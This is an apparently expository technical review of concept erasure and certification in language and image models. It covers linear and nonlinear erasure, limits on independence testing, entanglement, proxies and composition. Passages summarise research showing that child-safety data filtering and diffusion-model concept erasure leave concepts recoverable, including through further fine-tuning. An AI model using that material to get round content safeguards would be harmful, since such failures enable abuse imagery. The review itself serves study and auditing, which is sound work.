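$$I(X;C) = H(C) - H(C|X) = 0.$$

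Here $H(C|X)$ is the uncertainty about glasses that remains after seeing the activations. The mutual information is zero exactly when $X$ and $C$ are independent. In that case, no predictor can use the activations to predict glasses better than it could without them, however much computing power it has.

For linear predictors, which output a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, Belrose and colleagues found an exact test. A representation guards a concept against all linear predictors, under every convex loss, if and only if

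$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, C) = 0.$$

This is the same as requiring the average activations to be identical for faces with and without glasses. (A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downwards, such as squared error or the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise.)

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average. A linear predictor's loss is therefore at least what it would be if every face were replaced by the average face of its group, with glasses or without. If the two averages are equal, all the replaced faces are identical, so the predictor must give the same answer for each. The other half shows that if the averages differ, starting from the best constant answer and changing the weights slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

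The theorem leads to a formula for erasing the concept, called LEACE:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. This edit changes the activations less than any other linear edit that achieves guardedness. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from the last layer of the language model BERT on a set of short biographies. Linear probes for gender fell to chance, while the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

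In practice, the developer has to estimate the covariance from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee then holds for that sample and does not automatically extend to new data. If an auditor trains a linear probe on the same sample, it scores exactly at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence that the guarantee holds on new data.

The gap between the sample and new data can be large. Suppose a layer has 768 independent activations, each with a variance of one, and glasses shift their average by a distance of 3. The best linear predictor of glasses is then right 93% of the time. If a developer fits LEACE to 1,000 faces, half of them with glasses, sampling error tilts the direction it removes, and some linear predictor will still typically be right about 78% of the time on new faces. With 100,000 faces, this falls to about 53%.

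### Two signs and their product

Even with perfect knowledge of the covariance, linear erasure can leave a concept completely intact. Take two independent activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that a face has glasses when their product $C = x_1x_2$ is $+1$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, C) = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2 x_2] = \mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

and the same holds for $x_2$. The representation already guards glasses against linear predictors, so LEACE finds nothing to remove and returns the activations unchanged. A probe that can multiply the two numbers is right every time.

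Even under the linear guarantee, a linear rule can partly predict the concept. For example, the rule "glasses if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$" gives the right answer for three of the four combinations of signs. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and a count of mistakes is not convex.

A generator's later layers are nonlinear and can easily compute functions such as products, so the generator may use a concept that no linear probe detects. Belrose and colleagues say that guardedness stops a model from using a concept only if the family of predictors is expressive enough relative to the model. They conjecture that protecting a concept against nonlinear predictors in general, without wrecking the representation, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, they add, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and every feasible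 probe would fail even though the mutual information between the two was at its maximum.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Erasing a concept against every predictor is easy if nothing else matters, since a developer can replace every representation with the same row of zeros. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much other information can survive. They call erasure perfect when $I(Z;C) = 0$, and show that in this case

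$$I(Z;X) \le H(X|C).$$

The erased version $Z$ can keep no more information about the original $X$ than is left to learn once we know whether the face has glasses ($C$). It reaches this limit only if $X$ can be rebuilt exactly from $Z$ and $C$ together.

Whether an erasure function can reach the limit depends on the data. Suppose there are only four possible representations. Faces with glasses are equally likely to have the first or the second, and faces without glasses are equally likely to have the third or the fourth. An erasure function can send the first and third to one output and the second and fourth to another. The output then carries no information about glasses and keeps one bit of information about the representation, which is the most the limit allows.

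Now suppose that the split among faces without glasses is 90 to 10, and that half of all faces have glasses. No one-to-one matching gives both groups the same distribution, so the function has to choose the output for some representations at random. If it matches the 90–10 group to the 50–50 one, erasure is still perfect, but the output keeps only about 0.55 bits of a possible 0.73. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this approach in their erasure functions, but they have no general solution for the best common distribution when the groups differ.

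Their results assume a finite set of representations, and that no representation occurs both with the concept and without it. The erasure function also needs the distribution of each group, which the researchers had to estimate from samples for real embeddings. They measured what was left of the concept by training a classifier, which gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. A measured leak of zero therefore shows only that the classifier failed to find the concept, even though the erasure method comes with a proof.

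### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a method that works on ordinary continuous activations. An encoder $e$ turns a representation $x$ into a code $z = e(x)$ of 512 numbers. A decoder $d$ receives both the code and the true value of the concept, $c$, and tries to rebuild $x$. Training minimises an estimate, made from the training examples, of

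$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - d(z, c)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence between the code and the concept. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only when the two are independent. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, the code does not need to encode it, and the two terms need not conflict.

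The theorem assumes that each representation comes from the concept and some other content $U$, that different combinations never give the same representation, and that $U$ is independent of the concept. (If they are dependent, some of the content worth keeping itself reveals the concept.) If the decoder then rebuilds every representation exactly and the code is independent of the concept,

$$I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U).$$

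The code reaches the limit of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, and no predictor of any kind can read the concept from it.

Independence alone ensures that no predictor can use the code to infer the concept. Exact reconstruction also ensures that the erasure destroyed nothing else. So the theorem doesn't help an auditor with the hard part, showing that a particular trained code is independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training uses finite samples and "is not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions".

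In their experiments on BERT's representations of the biographies, a probe with five hidden layers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy after erasure, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy in predicting profession, from 28 options, was about 74%. The best earlier method kept only about 61% at a similar level of gender leakage, even though it was trained with profession labels. More gender information remained in representations from a LLaMA model, where gender accuracy was around 63%.

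Simai and colleagues also tested the erased codes with other kinds of probes. One test used tweets in two dialects of English as a stand-in for the writer's race. Guessing would score 50.1%. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, 57.3%. An auditor using only the neural network would have found less than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour classifier revealed.

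### Replacing a non-significant test with a bound

An auditor can test for independence directly, without choosing a probe. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC between code and dialect on tweets held out from training. They shuffled the dialect labels 500 times to see how large a value chance alone would produce. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each.

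With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test always found dependence in the original representations but never in the erased codes. With 2,000 tweets, it found dependence in the erased codes in 4 of the 20 samples. With 5,000, it did so in 13 of the 20 on one dataset and 10 of the 20 on another, where chance alone would produce about one detection in 20. The erasure had reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but the codes were not independent of dialect, and an auditor who stopped at 1,000 tweets would have missed the remaining dependence.

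More data would not turn such a test into a proof. For example, an activation could be stored to many binary digits, with glasses present exactly when the twentieth digit is 1. The activation would determine the concept completely, but values with and without glasses would alternate so finely that an ordinary test on a few thousand faces would detect no pattern. *BET on Independence* (2016) shows more generally that for any test and any sample size, there are distributions with complete dependence that the test cannot distinguish from independence.

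That result holds even when the auditor has independent samples. Testing is harder still when the samples depend on one another, as video frames and successive chat messages do. *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (2026) proves that, for sequences whose long-run statistics are stable, no test of whether two sequences are independent is guaranteed to eventually reach the right answer. Any test that eventually detects every dependence will, for some pair of independent sequences, keep returning to false-alarm rates of about 50% or more.

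An auditor can choose a tolerance $\Delta$ and reverse the burden of proof. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis of independence, so a small sample favours the developer. A test with a tolerance starts from the hypothesis that the dependence is larger than $\Delta$, and the developer needs enough data to reject it. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance correlations* (2024) describes tests of this type, which let researchers proceed as if two quantities were approximately independent, with a controlled chance of error.

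Suppose a developer must show that a given probe is right at most 52% of the time on balanced data. If the probe scores exactly 50% on 1,000 new faces, the 95% upper bound on its true accuracy is 52.6%, so the developer has not yet shown this. The same score on about 1,700 faces would be enough. The developer also needs to check the test's error rate, because many such tests are exact only for very large samples. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (2026) reports simulations in which some tests with a nominal 5% chance of wrongly declaring near-independence did so up to 13% of the time.

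This bound covers only one probe. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) bounds every predictor by limiting the number of values the representation can take. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best possible predictor of a sensitive attribute therefore makes the best single guess for each cell. The researchers count the people with each value of the attribute in each cell, put a confidence interval around each share, and combine the intervals into an upper bound on that predictor's accuracy that holds with 95% confidence.

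The bound is on demographic disparity, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier gives a positive prediction. For one encoder of health records, with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier that predicted a health outcome had a disparity of 26.2%, and the certified maximum for any classifier was 39.1%. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had disparities below the certified maximum.

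The same certificate limits how well anyone can predict age from the representation. If $T$ is the certified maximum, no predictor can have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two age groups) above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{T}{2}$, which here is about 70%. This limit is too high to show that the representation carries no information about age. In another experiment on the same records, the maximum fell to 12%, which limits balanced accuracy to 56%.

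A generator's activations take far too many values for this method. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction and lets the user set both the tolerance and the confidence level. Its program trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, then uses separate data to bound how well the adversary does. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, the program returns "No Solution Found", an option that certification would also benefit from. But the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which training only approximates. For large continuous representations, the method therefore handles the statistical part of the problem but doesn't rule out a better probe.

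### One representation under one set of data

A face generator can still draw glasses even if one of its layers is provably independent of them. In the example with two signs, suppose the layer holds only $x_1$, while $x_2$ reaches the output by another route, as a prompt does when it enters a diffusion model at several layers. Because $x_1$ alone is independent of $x_1x_2$, no predictor can detect glasses from this layer better than chance. But a later layer can multiply the two numbers and put glasses on half the faces.

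The proof also depends on the data. If $x_2$ is always $+1$ with a different set of prompts, the concept equals $x_1$, and the layer that held no information about glasses now perfectly predicts whether they are present.

One response is to erase the concept at every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech in several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The smallest LLaMA model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Erasing at every layer prevents recovery of the concept at more points in the model, but only by linear predictors. Simai and colleagues found that editing one of the earlier layers of a language model did not fully work, because later layers partly restored the concept from words whose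 activations had not been edited, so they edited the final layer instead.

A proof about a generator's last layer would be more useful, because that layer's activations determine the picture. If the activations carried no information about whether the picture contains glasses, then either every picture would contain glasses or none would, and a single picture without glasses would show that none do. But proving this amounts to proving that the generator never produces glasses for those inputs, which is no easier to do from the activations than from the pictures.

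A model can still generate a concept that is nearly absent from its code. The code in Simai and colleagues' autoencoder holds almost no information about gender, but the decoder produces a representation of either gender on request. When the researchers gave the decoder the opposite gender to the one in the biography, a classifier trained on the original representations recognised the new gender more than 99% of the time.

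## Where entangled factors prevent certification

Entanglement, the mixing of a concept with other factors, makes it hard to remove glasses cleanly from a face generator, and it obstructs certification in three ways. Older people wear glasses more often than younger ones, and this correlation sets a mathematical limit on what a representation can keep after glasses are erased. Many small details also accompany glasses, and these proxies can reveal the concept, which mostly makes leaks hard to find. Finally, a model that has learned about faces and eyewear separately can combine them. Because of this ability, called composition, even clean training data does not guarantee that the model is free of the concept.

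### The cost of erasing a correlated concept

Suppose that half of all people are old and half wear glasses, and that the two go together 90% of the time: 90% of the old people wear glasses, and 90% of the young people don't. A developer wants a representation $Z$ that carries no information about glasses, $C$, but still conveys age, $U$. The most it can convey about age follows from a short chain:

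$$I(U;Z) \le I(U,C;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(U;Z|C) = I(U;Z|C) \le H(U|C).$$

What $Z$ reveals about age cannot exceed what it reveals about age and glasses together. That total is the information about glasses, which is zero by assumption, plus the information about age for someone who already knows about the glasses. The second part cannot exceed the uncertainty about age that remains once the glasses are known. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* applies the same reasoning to the whole representation, and here it applies to a single factor. In the example,

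$$H(U|C) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

Age originally carried one bit of information, so more than half of it is lost regardless of the model's size or the erasure method.

Rassouli and Gündüz (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy*, prove a version that allows a small leak. If the representation reveals $\epsilon$ bits about the concept, it can keep at most $H(U|C) + \epsilon$ bits about the other factor. Keeping the full bit about age would therefore leak at least 0.53 bits about glasses.

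The limit of 0.47 bits also cannot be reached in this example. Rassouli and Gündüz give a scheme that is optimal when the concept has two values, and here it keeps only 0.2 bits. The representation assigns the mark "old" to every old person without glasses and to one in nine old people with glasses. It assigns "young" to every young person with glasses and to one in nine young people without glasses. Everyone else gets a blank. Among people with glasses, 10% get "old", 10% get "young" and 80% get a blank, and the percentages are the same among people without glasses. The mark is therefore independent of whether a person wears glasses, and it gives the age of one person in five.

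A different representation could record only whether a person's age and glasses match in the usual way. This is also independent of glasses, but anyone who learns about the glasses from another source can use it to work out the age exactly. It provides the full 0.47 bits about age to someone who knows about the glasses and no information about age to anyone else. The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues can store this kind of information in its code, because its decoder receives the concept separately.

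Both representations need access to the glasses as well as the age. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives the condition under which a representation computed from the other factor alone can be independent of the concept and still carry some information. The vectors of the concept's probabilities, one for each value of the factor, must be linearly dependent. Here the vectors are $(0.9, 0.1)$ for old people and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for young ones. These are linearly independent, so a representation computed from age alone must discard everything, because any output that made "old" more likely would also make glasses more likely. If the factor has more values than the concept, some information can always be kept. In one of the paper's examples, the concept has two values and the data carries 1.75 bits. The limit on what can be kept is 1.62 bits, and the best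 possible scheme keeps 0.91.

Correlation prevents certification in principle when the claim is that nobody can decode the concept from a representation that must also keep a correlated factor. A claim that a generator never produces glasses can still be certified despite the correlation. If no picture has glasses, then $C$ is constant across the pictures, $H(U|C)$ equals $H(U)$, and the pictures can retain all the information about age. A company that assesses real applicants cannot use this approach because it cannot make their sex or ethnicity constant.

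The limit also depends on the population. In a collection where glasses are equally common at every age, erasing them need not remove any information about age, but among ordinary users glasses and age are correlated.

### Models trained on correlated data

This limit remains even when every factor is labeled. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that a model cannot encode correlated factors in independent groups of latent variables. It proposes aiming for conditional independence instead, which roughly means that the latents for age may predict glasses as well as age itself does, but no better. In the example above, a predictor that used those latents could still be right about glasses 90% of the time.

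In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied models trained without labels, such as the β-VAE, which draws its latents independently when it generates images. If age and glasses each had their own latent, the model would generate more young people with glasses than its training photographs contain. Under some smoothness conditions, they prove that a model with independent latents can match correlated data exactly only if its latents are entangled. Locatello and colleagues had shown that, when the factors are independent, a disentangled model is one of infinitely many that fit equally well. When the factors are correlated, no disentangled model of this type fits perfectly, and training tends to lead away from the disentangled latents an auditor needs.

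The researchers trained 4,260 models on simple images in which they had correlated pairs of factors, such as object size and viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, a score for how hard size and angle were to separate averaged 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. The score fell to 0.26 and 0.13 with weaker correlations, and to 0.08 with none. The effect was much smaller on images of a robot arm, where the score rose only from 0.16 to 0.20.

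In the model with the best DCI score at the strongest correlation, one latent changed size and angle together along their usual relationship. A second latent changed them in the opposite direction. Such latents often stayed within combinations of size and angle that the training images contained. An auditor who swept the first latent could easily label it "size" and overlook the change in angle. The standard disentanglement scores, computed over all factors, did not reveal the entanglement either.

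Träuble and colleagues removed much of the entanglement with a few labels. They used labelled examples to find the two mixed latents and replaced them with predictions of the true factors. With 100 labels, the score for the most strongly correlated pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The correction failed in some cases where the values had no natural order, as with colours, or where other latents were also mixed in.

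Weak supervision worked better. The researchers also used Locatello and colleagues' method for learning from pairs of images, with pairs that differed in one factor. These models often reached a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was, even though the pairs preserved it. It is difficult to collect such pairs of images of people. A photographer can take someone's picture with and without glasses, but Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to vary a sensitive attribute such as sex or race while keeping everything else fixed.

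A perfect score is compatible with the limit of 0.47 bits, because two latents can control separate features and still be statistically dependent. A repaired model might have one latent that changes only age and another that changes only glasses, so a developer could lock the glasses latent with more confidence. But when the model encodes photographs of real people, the age latent would still predict who wears glasses.

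Simai and colleagues simulated the loss step by step. They gave each artificial example three independent properties, $U_0$, $U_1$ and $U_2$, each following a standard bell curve. They then computed a score

$$s = \alpha U_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and divided the scores into four equally large groups to get the concept. At $\alpha = 0$, the concept is independent of all three properties, and at $\alpha = 1$, $U_0$ determines it completely. At nine values of $\alpha$, the researchers trained a new conditional autoencoder on 6,000 examples.

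At every setting, a probe could guess the concept from the erased code only at about the chance rate of 25%. $U_1$ and $U_2$ remained almost fully recoverable, while $U_0$ became steadily harder to recover as $\alpha$ grew. The erasure therefore removed only what the correlation forced it to remove. Most of $U_0$ survived up to $\alpha = 0.5$, but this is a modest result because $U_0$ and the concept share at most 0.21 bits at that setting, compared with 0.53 bits for age and glasses in the example above.

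The same simulation showed that a common check, running a classifier on edited examples, can miss errors in the edits. Simai and colleagues used the decoder to change each example's concept while keeping its other properties, and a classifier recognised the new concept every time at every setting. Because they had built the data themselves, they could also calculate what each example should have become. Measured against these correct answers, the average squared error grew from 0.011 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.206 at $\alpha = 1$. (Leaving the examples unchanged would have given an error of about 1.5.) Real photographs have no known correct answer, so an auditor using only the classifier would miss a similar loss of accuracy.

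### Proxies

Age is an obvious proxy for glasses, and a developer can plan for it. Other proxies are traces that people cannot see or name. For example, Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that models could predict patients' recorded race from medical images.

A proxy can be strong even if every trace in it is weak. Suppose a picture has 401 independent details, each of which predicts with 55% accuracy whether the concept is present. Nobody would notice any of them, but a majority vote over all 401 is right about 98% of the time. If a developer found and removed a hundred of them, the vote over the rest would still be right 96% of the time.

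Hidden proxies defeat an audit that relies on inspecting pictures, latents or named features. A predictor trained on labelled examples can still use traces that nobody has identified, and a statistical test of independence does not require naming them either. For detection, hidden proxies are therefore a practical obstacle that good labels can reduce. Removing them is harder, because a trace that matters for some other purpose is a correlated factor, and the limit $H(U|C)$ applies to it.

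In an experiment with language models, Simai and colleagues took prompts that were equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic and sorted them into 20 topics by similarity. Topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. Probes on the model's original activations reached 86.8%, and new probes still reached 77.1% after the researchers converted the activations to a non-toxic version. Topic could account for most of the remaining accuracy above the 50% expected by chance, and no method could push accuracy below 71.4% without destroying information about the topic.

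An auditor could accept the topic as a permitted proxy and require that no predictor do better than one that uses only the topic. The converted activations would fail that standard by 5.7 percentage points, which is much more informative than failing to reach 50%. This approach resembles conditional independence, and it works only for proxies that someone has thought to list. It may also be the wrong standard if the law forbids decisions that disadvantage a group through a proxy, because permitting the proxy would then certify illegal behaviour.

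### Combining permitted parts

A model can also output a concept that was missing from its training data. Träuble and colleagues saw a simple form of this in the model whose latents mixed size and angle. They gave it images with combinations of the two that had essentially no chance of occurring in training. The model reconstructed them correctly, and its latents arranged the new combinations as a natural extension of the old ones.

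In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) trained a variational autoencoder to generate combinations of digit and colour that were not in its training data. They started with 60,000 handwritten digits in which each digit always had the same colour. They added 600 examples, with some labels, that showed one digit in every colour and every digit in one colour. The model learned to generate all 100 combinations, although only about a quarter of them were in its training data.

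Shao and colleagues considered this a success because they wanted to free generators from accidental patterns in their data. But a disentangled model that draws its latents independently will produce every combination of their values, including any that a developer kept out of the training set. So although disentanglement makes single concepts easier to find and lock, it also makes it harder for an auditor to claim that a combination is absent.

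The most serious combination is a child in a sexual image. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on legal adult material might combine the two even if its training data contained no illegal images. Child-safety organisations have therefore recommended removing children from any training set that contains adult sexual content, and several large AI companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filtering works. They could not lawfully or ethically test the real concept, so they substituted glasses for the sexual content and tested "a child wearing glasses".

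The researchers began by comparing more than 20 automatic ways of detecting anyone under 18 in photographs or drawings. The best one combined a model that analyzes the image with a search of the caption for words associated with children. It found 93.9% of the children in a labelled sample but also flagged 35% of the images without children. From a collection of 2.3 million images, it removed 27.2% and left behind an estimated 9,800 images of children. On a second collection, with 34 million images of faces, it detected 87.3% of the children and missed about 519,000 images.

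The researchers then trained text-to-image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection, and asked people to judge whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses. Raters were much less confident that the filtered models' images showed the concept, and the children they saw in those images looked about 15 years old on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models.

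Filtering still gave weak protection. For the filtered models, the chance of at least one success reached 95% within 12 attempts on the smaller collection and 9 on the larger, so roughly 23% and 30% of single attempts succeeded. Both rates are far too high for an auditor who needs a rate below one in a million. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect even less in commercial models, because a filter with the same accuracy misses more images of children in a larger collection.

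Further training on images of children removed nearly all the remaining protection. The researchers conclude that this kind of filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps its model's weights private and none when it releases them.

These experiments cannot separate the effect of composition from the effect of images that the filter missed. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a cartoon creature that first appeared in November 2022, after the model's release. The model did not produce the creature from its name or from any of 20 descriptions, with five images generated for each. After further training on 200 pictures of the creature, the model showed it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 generated images. In this test, perfect filtering prevented ordinary prompts from producing the new concept, but it did not stop the model from learning the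 concept quickly and combining it with one it already had.

A model could hardly assemble a cartoon character from other features, because the character's design is arbitrary. But children resemble young adults, so a model might still be able to approximate a child even after perfect filtering. Glasses are also an imperfect substitute for sexual content, and nobody can lawfully test how well results for glasses carry over to it.

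A more drastic filter that removes one of the parts altogether may work better, because it leaves the model nothing to combine, at least until someone trains it further. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model that other researchers had trained without any images of people, and it did not produce people when prompted. But few developers would accept a general image generator that cannot draw a person.

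Composition therefore rules out, in principle, any certificate that rests only on the absence of the finished concept from the training data. Evidence from outputs can still support a claim, although it must cover more cases. Since nobody can test every prompt, Creţu and colleagues suggest requiring that a specified attacker need an unreasonably long time:

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}.$$

Here $t_1$ is the time to modify the model, $t_2$ is the time to generate and check one image, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability $\alpha$. The limit $t_{\max}$ might be 20 years. This makes a certificate possible against a particular attacker, though a better attacker could invalidate it.

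### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Removing a concept can also affect other concepts entangled with it. Creţu and colleagues tested this by prompting their models for concepts that often appear alongside children. The model trained on the filtered collection of faces was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in that collection had contained children. Models trained on either filtered collection generated mothers who looked older. A more selective filter, which wrongly removed fewer images, fixed some of these problems but caused others. A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in nearly all comparisons, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the damage.

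Editing a finished model can do more harm. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion. The test prompts combined each of 79 everyday objects with optional sizes, colours and materials, for 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Each model generated four images per prompt, and automatic classifiers checked whether the images contained the requested objects.

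Before erasure, the target concept appeared in about 93% of the images generated from prompts for it. Afterwards it still appeared in 23–34%, depending on the method. The rate for concepts that the methods were supposed to preserve fell from 92% to 53–67%, with the largest drops for those closest in meaning to the erased concept. Erasing "red car", for example, could make the model worse at generating red buses.

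Some of this damage is avoidable. The method that left the most of the target concept (34%) also preserved the least of everything else (53%), while another method left 30% and preserved 67%. The better methods still involved a trade-off. The most thorough one reduced the target to 23% but preserved only 58% of the rest. These figures don't show how well a future method could do.

Erasing a broad concept can also leave the specific concepts within it intact. When Saha and colleagues erased a category such as "vehicle", more specific members such as "car" still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Erasing several members one at a time removed the category more effectively than erasing them all at once or erasing only the category. A certificate for a broad concept therefore has to list the specific concepts it covers, and the auditor has to test them separately.

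In other cases, part of the concept moved to another object. After a developer erases "couch", a request for a blue couch and a potted plant can produce a blue plant. Saha and colleagues found that such leakage was 17–26% higher after erasure than before. A couch detector would count this picture as a successful erasure, although the couch's description still affected it. A misplaced colour hardly matters, but a distinctive element of an artist's style could move in the same way.

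### Theorems about erasure and disentanglement

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents theorems that seem to settle many of these problems. The method trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that predicts from a picture whether the prompt contained the concept. Erasure succeeds when the mutual information $I(C;X)$ is 0, where $C$ is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and $X$ is the picture. According to the theorems, this condition protects against adversarial prompts and combinations with other concepts, but reaching it requires a larger trade-off as entanglement increases.

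The condition is the wrong one for certifying absence, because $C$ describes the prompt, not the picture. A generator that draws glasses on every face, whatever the prompt, satisfies it. The condition is also too strict. Suppose 90% of the prompts that mention glasses are set in a library, compared with 10% of the others. By the same calculation as for age and glasses, the pictures must omit most of the information about whether the prompt asked for a library to satisfy the condition exactly.

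The bound on how much information remains is wrong as well. Fu and colleagues state that

$$I(C;X) \le \log\frac{1}{1-2e^*},$$

where $e^*$ is the error rate of the best possible discriminator. They say that the leak vanishes as $e^*$ approaches 50%, but the right-hand side then grows without limit. When $e^*$ is zero, the discriminator always knows whether the prompt contained the concept, yet the bound says that the pictures carry no information about it. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which here limits the leak from below and not from above.

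A correct bound exists for prompts that are equally likely to contain the concept or not. If a picture leaves the best discriminator with a chance $q \le \tfrac12$ of being wrong, the remaining uncertainty about the prompt is at least $2q$ bits. Averaging over all pictures gives

$$I(C;X) \le 1 - 2e^* \text{ bits},$$

which does fall to zero as $e^*$ approaches 50%. But, like the guarantee of Luo and colleagues, it assumes the best possible adversary.

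The theorem about entanglement has a different weakness. Fu and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the information about $C$ in images from prompts that do not mention the concept. Taken literally, this definition makes $C$ always 0, so every concept has zero entanglement. Even with a better definition, the theorem shows only that the damage to other images is at least some increasing function of entanglement, without giving the function. It therefore cannot be used to calculate the damage, whereas the limit $H(U|C)$ can. Erasing more entangled concepts may well do more damage, as the experiments of Saha and colleagues suggest.

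A valid theorem would help most with composition. Fu and colleagues claim that if $I(C;X) = 0$, then $I(C;X|C') = 0$ for every independent concept $C'$, so an erased concept cannot return when a prompt combines it with another. A small example refutes this. Let half of the prompts mention glasses and, independently, half mention a beach. Suppose the model draws glasses whenever a prompt mentions exactly one of the two. Half of all faces then have glasses whether or not the prompt mentions them, so $I(C;X) = 0$. But anyone who knows whether the prompt mentioned a beach can tell from the picture whether it mentioned glasses, so $I(C;X|C')$ is one bit.

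The proof assumes that the erased concept $C$ has no effect on the picture once the other concept $C'$ is known, which is what it needs to show. When the two concepts are independent, this holds exactly when the picture and $C'$ together carry no information about $C$, or $I(C;X,C') = 0$. A developer would have to establish this for every other concept and also for groups of them, since a leak may appear only when a prompt combines three concepts in a particular way. With 1,000 other concepts, there are 499,500 pairs alone to check.

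## Auditing without labelled examples or generated outputs

Nearly every check so far has needed pictures labelled "glasses" or "no glasses", or the freedom to generate new pictures and look at them, but an auditor may have neither. A little-known illustrator may have published only a few dozen pictures. Someone who fears that a generator can reproduce their face may not want to hand over photographs to find out. Holding or making sexual images of children is a crime. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that in the United States and several other jurisdictions, even a failed attempt to generate such an image is unlawful, whatever its purpose.

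### The UK law on testing

UK law makes it risky for developers to test even their own models. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography, or intimate images of people who had not consented, or as facing significant legal risk if they did.

The memorandum accompanied an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that the government tabled on 12 November. The amendment would let ministers authorise testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named two candidates: AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet. When the House of Lords debated the amendment on 27 November, peers heard that testers would have to meet "rigorous conditions"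 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether a technology "may have been made or adapted" for creating prohibited material, or test whether it can be used to create such material. The investigation is aimed at something like an adapter trained on illegal images, while the test is aimed at a general-purpose generator that might produce them even though nobody built it to.

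Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026. Section 111 gives the minister the power to create a defence, and section 112 lists the offences that a defence can cover. The defence does not exist until the minister makes regulations and Parliament approves them. Until then, a company that generates an illegal image while testing its model cannot rely on section 111.

The Act also makes it an offence to possess a program made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, though this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, possessing a harmful adapter could be a crime, even for an auditor who never runs it. People who are preventing, detecting or investigating crime have a defence, and the testing regulations could add another.

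### Sampling when someone may look at the outputs

An auditor can check for glasses, a famous face or an artist's style by generating pictures and looking at them. If none of $n$ independent samples shows the concept, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate $p$ is at most about $3/n$. So after 3,000 samples without glasses, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about one picture in a thousand has them, for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

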